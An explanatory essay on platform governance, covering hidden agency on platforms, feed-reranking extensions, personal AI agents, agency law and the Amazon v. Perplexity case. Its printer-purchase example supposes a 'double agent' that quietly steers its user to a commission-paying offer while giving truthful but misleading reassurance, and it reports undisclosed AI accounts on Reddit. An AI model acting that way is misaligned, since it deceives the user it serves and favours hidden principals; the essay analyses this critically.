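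The last arrangement gives the institution less control but makes it easier to hold to account. A hospital that has waited too long for an organ can question the institution, dispute its records and perhaps get a norm revised. A system could combine control with accountability by relaying messages through one program, announcing every change it makes, and letting hospitals challenge those changes before a separate body. Charpenay and colleagues present their arrangements as research ideas and have not tested them with hospitals.

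### What the platform cannot see

Conscientious design regulates what participants do through the platform, not how they decide to do it, so the same rules can apply to people and programs, whatever their competence or motives.

This works for a rule such as "no more than ten comments a day", but not for a rule about who is acting. On r/changemyview, for example, a ban on undisclosed AI accounts did not help the moderators recognise the Zurich team's accounts, although every comment passed through Reddit.

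Participants can also coordinate outside the platform. If Hospital B had offered its kidney by telephone, the system would have recorded only the offer of 0.7, and the monitor would have found nothing wrong.

The 2016 manifesto anticipates this problem with a television game show in which players form alliances to vote together. The designers can count the joint vote and ignore how the players agreed on it, or they can require players to form alliances through the system and regulate that process too. The second option would make more of the coordination visible, but it would also put private conversations on record, and players could still telephone one another outside the system.

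The problem is greater on the open web, where an agent may act on many sites in different countries. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) assumes that nobody can control all these agents centrally, and calls on researchers to develop norms and policies that agents can interpret across organisations. It also reports that companies had barely begun to adopt the specialised programming tools that researchers had built for such agents.

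### An owner who controls both the rules and the code

A public rule shows how the software treats people but not why the owner chose that rule. The company in the ride-hailing example could announce that ratings affect who gets a job without disclosing that it wants to push out drivers who refuse low-fare trips. Its rules, its code and the drivers' experience would all match, so comparing them would not reveal the motive.

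In their 2021 paper, Noriega and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much control a platform's owners should have. They promise that "the entire stakeholder population acquires control" of the platform's development. They contrast this with how outsiders usually impose changes to serve their own "possibly hidden" goals. But they also have owners take the lead in defining the rules.

In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (2022), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues prioritize different stakeholders' values at different stages. The owner starts the design process and decides when to launch, and the owner's values take priority at that point. Users' values come first when the platform is evaluated and updated. The owner then decides whether to release the new version, so the owner could reject anything the users asked for.

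Owners may also profit from concealment, and Instacart used it as a selling point to retailers. Conscientious design gives such a company no reason to change. The manifesto more or less concedes this, dismissing attempts to reform existing platforms as "Quixotic fighting of Facebook windmills". It proposes building new platforms, developing ways to test existing ones, and offering add-ons for them. This is realistic, but it leaves the platforms that most people use largely as they are.

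One possible safeguard is norms about changing norms, which Charpenay and colleagues raise as a subject for research. For example, a ride-hailing company might have to give drivers 30 days' notice of a new matching rule and put it to a vote, while the software logged every change for auditors. But the company could still run code that differed from what it had published. Someone independent would need access to its servers to check, and the company would be unlikely to allow this unless a law or contract required it.

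*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) explains why it is a weak defence for owners to say that nobody has to join. People accept whatever terms a company offers because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate. The paper lists several conditions for valid consent, including that people agree freely, that their beliefs are true and complete, and that the other party does not mislead them or have power over them.

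Hidden agency and inadequate empowerment undermine different conditions on this list. OkCupid users lacked relevant facts, while some Uber drivers accepted dynamic pricing because they felt they had no alternative.

Singh also considers people who have not joined the platform. For example, before an agent posts a photo of its user with friends, it should make sure that the friends agree. Ideally, in his view, an action would require the consent of everyone it might harm. This rule works well for a photo but not for a whole business, because any taxi driver could have vetoed Uber under it.

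### When stakeholders want different things

The 2022 paper uses an imaginary railway's ticket platform to show how designers might handle competing values. The railway wants to fill its trains, while passengers want to travel in comfort. The designers choose measurable indicators for each group's values and then combine them.

The paper does not work this through with numbers, but suppose that the designers are choosing between two targets for how full the trains should be:

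| Seats filled | Railway's score | Passengers' score | Combined, equal weights | Combined, 80% weight for the railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

With equal weights, the emptier trains win. If the railway's score counts for 80%, the crowded trains win, although nobody's values have changed. The important decision is who sets the weights, and an owner could hide that decision in a technical document.

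In 2021, Noriega and colleagues deliberately did not prescribe a method for combining values, arguing that designers should make choices that suit each case and that they can defend. The 2023 paper assumes that the stakeholders in the design process reach consensus at each stage. Eighteen parents who know one another might manage that, but it is much less likely among eBay's buyers and sellers, whose interests in the rating system conflict.

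Some stakeholders would not be part of that consensus. The 2022 paper gives owners, engineers and users a say in the design. It classes people in the towns the trains serve as indirect stakeholders, who are affected but take no part in decisions. Designers could correct this by giving these people a say in the design too, as value-sensitive design's attention to non-users suggests.

Agreement on values does not guarantee a good result either. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* warns that a system may support a value in theory but fail to uphold it once people start using it. This is a good reason to let people revise the rules after launch, as the uHelp cycle is meant to allow.

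### What participants have changed

*Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) contrasts the top-down way companies usually design platforms with the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted, including that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

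Poblet and Sierra compared uHelp with these principles and judged that it did very well on four, including clear membership and monitoring, and reasonably well on graduated penalties. They saw room for improvement in collective rule-making and conflict resolution, and considered coordination between groups not yet relevant. Sierra helped develop uHelp, so the high ratings deserve some caution, but the criticisms are more credible for the same reason. The two weak areas matter most for stakeholder empowerment, because a community that has good monitoring but no way to change its rules could end up enforcing a bad rule more efficiently.

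The parents did influence the app's design. At the first meeting they asked for three more kinds of request: getting general help, having something delivered, and finding a substitute, for example at work. They also wanted to set levels of trust and friendship separately for each task, so that collecting a child could require more trust than fetching groceries. The developers added all of this.

*Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2018) describes a similar project for Wikipedia, a recommender for WikiProjects, which are groups of editors who work on a shared subject. The designers studied people's values, worked with the community, and repeatedly tested and refined the tool. Chen and Zhu conclude that value-sensitive design could be a viable way to balance different values. This claim is modest and concerns a single tool, not the rules of Wikipedia.

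League of Legends players decided real cases through the Tribunal but had no vote on its rules or its closure. The uHelp parents had more influence over the design, but only when the developers asked for their views.

*Hic sunt leones*, a paper on social media, argues that platforms should support grassroots institutions through which users can decide their own norms. uHelp's planned voting system would be a small example. Members could change a norm at any time without waiting for a developer to consult them, although whoever ran the servers could still take away their ability to vote.

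## Can users' own software give them back control?

Software that acts for a user can already reorder their feed or do their shopping without the platform's help. It gives users less control than it seems to, because the platform can block it and the company that makes it may have interests of its own. Even if every user gets better results, users as a group may still have no say in the platform's rules.

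The 2016 manifesto that named hidden agency proposed plug-ins to add missing protections to existing platforms. Browser extensions, small programs that can change a web page before the user sees it, now do something similar.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

Suppose a woman wants to see fewer insults on X. An extension could reorder her feed like this:

1. She opens X, and its servers send her browser a batch of posts in the order X has chosen.
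2. The extension reads the posts before the page displays them.
3. A language model scores each post for hostility.
4. The extension moves the most hostile posts down, and the browser displays the new order.

X doesn't have to agree, because the posts have already reached her computer. But the extension can only rearrange what X sent, so it can't bring back a friend's post that X left out. It also has no effect on X's phone app.

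Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method in a ten-day experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). The 1,256 participants agreed to install an extension that used a language model to find posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility towards the other party. Some participants saw fewer of these posts than usual and others saw more, while control groups kept their normal exposure.

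Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about two points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more ended up about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare its size to about three years of change in American attitudes.

The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, because participants were randomly assigned to different feeds. It is weaker evidence that such extensions would help in everyday use, since it doesn't show how long the change lasted, and the researchers, not the users, chose which posts to move. The software also shifted feelings in both directions, so an extension advertised as calming a feed could secretly make it more hostile, and few people would notice a two-point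 change in themselves.

Extensions also depend on the company that makes the browser. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how Google redesigned the part of Chrome that ad blockers rely on. Ad blockers could previously inspect each request a page made and cancel it. Under the new design, announced in 2019, they have to submit a limited list of rules in advance. Google said this improved security and speed, but the company also sells advertising. People who know about the difference can switch to Firefox, which still has the old capabilities.

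### Feed choices under European law

Users in the EU can change some feeds without extra software. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to make any choice of rankings they offer easy to find. Under Article 38, only the largest platforms and search engines must offer a choice, with at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. That version need not be chronological, so a video site could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular clips.

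The Act does not require platforms to report how many people switch, and little public data exists. Early audits cited by Gamba and colleagues found that platforms had taken only limited steps to implement the required choices.

Evidence from investing suggests that many people would keep the default anyway. In one study that Gamba and colleagues cite, customers of a robo-adviser, a program that invests people's savings, stayed at the default of 50% shares even if they had previously held only shares. First-time users were the least likely to change it. Most people presumably care more about their savings than about the order of posts. If so, the default feed matters more than the alternatives, and the platform still chooses the default.

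### The case for agents that serve users

A personal agent could do much more than an extension, since it can act on many sites and make decisions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that society should promote agents that work only for their users. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Agents will eventually handle most of what people do online, including shopping and finding news.
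2. Whoever controls an agent can use it to steer its user, and an agent that sees everything a person does can steer more precisely than a feed.
3. Without intervention, platform companies will control most agents, because they already have the users, data and money.
4. An agent could instead represent its user alone, ideally running on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.
5. Such agents would weaken platforms' hold on people. For example, an agent could combine several social media feeds into one, so that leaving any one platform would cost less.

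They conclude that governments should support open models and affordable computing power, promote common technical standards, and stop platforms from blocking users' agents.

The third premise has held up well so far. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. The first premise is still a forecast, and *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats it as an open question whether shoppers want agents at all.

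Kapoor and colleagues go too far when they call such agents a "pareto improvement", a change that makes nobody worse off. Platforms would lose revenue, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that the agents may embolden criminals. The more important doubts are whether the agents would be loyal to their users, whether platforms would allow them, and whether helping individuals would give users collective power.

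### A purchase with a hidden commission

In economics, a "principal-agent problem" can arise when one party acts for another but has different interests and knows things the other does not. Stocker and Lehr (2025) apply this idea to software in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. They warn of "double agents", software that appears to serve the user but also serves "shadow principals", such as its maker or an advertiser.

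Suppose Nadia asks her agent to buy a printer. It finds three offers, and some sellers pay the agent's maker a commission:

| Offer | Worth to Nadia | Price | Nadia's gain | Maker's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £150 | £100 | £50 | £0 |
| B | £150 | £112 | £38 | £9 |
| C | £120 | £105 | £15 | £12 |

A loyal agent would choose A. But suppose the maker has set the agent to maximise

Nadia's gain + w × commission

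where w is how much of Nadia's gain the maker would give up for £1 of commission. If w is 2, A scores 50, B scores 38 + 18 = 56, and C scores 15 + 24 = 39. The agent recommends B. Nadia is £12 worse off than with A, and the maker earns £9.

A small conflict of interest would not have changed the result, because B beats A only if w is more than 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.33. The agent would recommend C only if w were above about 7.7. A maker that wants to keep its customers has reason to avoid recommending C, because they would notice a bad printer.

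Nadia is unlikely to notice anything wrong with B, because it prints as well as A and the agent can truthfully tell her that B has good reviews. She could check by comparing the offers herself, but she is using an agent to avoid that work. Even if she later came across A, she would not know whether the agent had favoured B for the commission or had missed A.

Her own purchase history would not help much either. Suppose the agent has picked the second-best offer four times, and three of those picks earned a commission. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour sellers who pay commission and sellers who don't, at least three out of four would favour the payers 31% of the time. Pooling many users' records would give stronger evidence. If they showed 200 such mistakes, of which 140 earned a commission, chance could hardly be the explanation, because it would produce 100 on average, with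 a standard deviation of about 7. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as commission-paying sellers also supplying clearer product information.

### Tools that took on a second principal

Something similar happened to Adblock Plus, an ad blocker that had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, by an estimate that Gamba and colleagues cite. In 2011 its maker, Eyeo, began letting "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default, and charged larger advertisers for this. The programme was public and had written criteria, and German courts upheld it. But someone who installed Adblock Plus to block advertisements may not have realised that advertisers were paying its maker. A rival, uBlock Origin, refused to join the programme and lets users choose their own filter lists.

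Robo-advisers have conflicts of interest even though the law requires many of them to act in their customers' interests. Many earn money from affiliated funds, or by putting customers' spare cash into accounts that pay below-market interest. Audits from around 2018 to 2020 found that some of the questions advisers asked had no effect on the risk category they assigned to customers. Different advisers also gave the same customer quite different investments under the same risk label. These findings do not prove disloyalty, since carelessness or different methods could also explain them, but customers could not tell which was the cause.

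A personal agent can also serve someone other than its user without any commission. Stocker and Lehr point out that companies could influence it through its training data or the information they feed it. Running the agent on the user's own computer, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, would keep more of the user's data private but not remove preferences the model had already learned.

### Duties of loyalty and records of action

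Pattison and colleagues look to agency law, the old body of law about people who act for others. It imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience. Under these duties, an agent that Nadia sent to buy a printer would be doing wrong if it used her account to collect training data for its maker.

Such a duty could also remove the incentive in the printer example. If the maker had to pass its commission on to Nadia, B would be worth £38 + £9 = £47 to her, still less than A's £50. The maker would earn nothing extra by recommending B. A flat subscription fee would have a similar effect, as long as the maker took no other payments.

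A duty is of little use if nobody can detect a breach, so the agent would need to record the offers it found, how it ranked them, and what any seller paid. Existing login standards could document what Nadia authorised, but not whether the agent chose well. Kapoor and colleagues also propose certificates for agents that meet a standard of loyalty, and clearinghouses to check transactions between agents and provide a way to seek redress.

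Few users would read such records, and explanations written for users may even do harm. Research on robo-advisers cited by Gamba and colleagues found that explanations meant to satisfy transparency laws sometimes increased trust without improving understanding. An independent auditor could read the records and compare thousands of purchases, but would also have to run some searches because the maker could leave an offer out of the record.

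Industry may resist stronger duties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed extending conflict-of-interest rules to investment firms' algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Even a loyal agent is of little use if websites block it. The main legal test so far concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser itself communicates with Amazon.

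Amazon sued in November 2025. The two companies disagree about three things.

The first concern is security. Amazon objects that Comet sends sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reported. Perplexity says it stores users' login details on their own computers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Both could be right, because a password could stay on the user's computer while a screenshot of the account page sends the user's home address to Perplexity.

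Amazon says that apps that buy things for people should respect a shop's decision not to take part. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity maintains that the user's permission is enough because only users had access to Amazon's servers, and it called the lawsuit "bullying".

Amazon also accuses Perplexity of disguising its agent, because Comet did not disclose when software was shopping for a person. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity refused to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Perplexity had an obvious motive, since many websites block agents that identify themselves. But its refusal also prevented Amazon from applying milder limits to the Assistant alone, such as extra checks on large orders.

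### What the court decided

In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended that order and then threw it out on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, so the user accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent.

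The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling depends on Comet's design, in which the user's own browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray warn that courts might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop from its maker's servers.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law. The accusation could matter a great deal if it undermines the account of Comet's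 design that the ruling relies on.

The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim but doesn't give its users a right to shop through an agent. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead. Amazon could also close a customer's account, and few people would risk that to save a few minutes when buying a printer.

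Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's services. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Some shoppers may consider that an advantage, since an audit cited by Gamba and colleagues found that Amazon's recommendations favour its own brands over comparable products from other sellers.

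### When may a platform refuse an agent?

Pattison and colleagues, writing shortly before the August ruling, propose a general rule that if a person is entitled to use a service, a properly authorised agent should normally be able to use it for them. A platform could restrict the agent only to prevent a concrete harm, and only if the restriction works, no milder one would be enough, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

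Under this rule, Amazon could act on evidence that an agent mishandles passwords, but it should first consider requiring a safer way to log in. It could also limit traffic, since platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A support group could exclude agents because its members want to talk to people. Protecting a platform's own agent from competition would not be a valid reason to restrict other agents, and protecting the platform's advertising revenue might not be either.

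Their case is weak where they argue that a platform may object to a human stand-in because the stand-in could enjoy a service without paying for it, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. The software gains nothing, but its maker may collect commissions or data. A platform would have more reason to admit agents whose makers had given up such benefits, so a duty of loyalty could also help agents gain access.

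Kolt and Lazar co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on agents that serve users, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. No US law yet contains the proposed rule. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive in some cases, because customers pay for access without knowing its limits. They see more potential in new legislation and mention a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026.

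### Better inboxes, less say

Kapoor and colleagues hope agents could also help users act together. Agents might find people with the same complaint, compare contracts, or organise a group to leave a platform. This would have suited the eBay sellers whose associations collapsed partly because members had no time. But nobody has shown that agents can do this, and an agent would not remove the sellers' fear that eBay would retaliate.

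The history of spam filters is a warning. Gamba and colleagues describe how volunteers once kept shared lists of internet addresses that sent spam. The criteria were fairly open, and senders could contest a listing, though some lists unfairly blocked whole regions. From the mid-2000s, large email providers replaced these lists with programs trained on their own data. Inboxes improved a lot, but the programs give senders no reason when a message fails to arrive, and an industry group now sets many of the standards in closed meetings.

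Each user got a better service, while the public lost most of its ability to challenge how filtering works. Gamba and colleagues accept that their history can't show whether the improvement required the loss. Ad blocking suggests that it didn't. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy and change it. The list had flaws, including mistakes that lasted for weeks, but people could see and argue about them.

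Gamba and colleagues think personal agents are now developing the way spam filters did. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, while organisations that represent users have no formal role. The standard is still new enough to change, and giving those organisations a vote would be easier now than after thousands of services depend on it.

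Agents may also help some people more than others. Stocker and Lehr think the effects on bargaining can't be reliably forecast, but they ask whether an arms race will favour those with more money and skill. If it does, a large seller's agent might regularly outbargain a shopper's free one. People who don't use a platform would gain little leverage over it. A taxi driver who loses fares to Uber has no account to close or business to take elsewhere, however good the driver's agent is.
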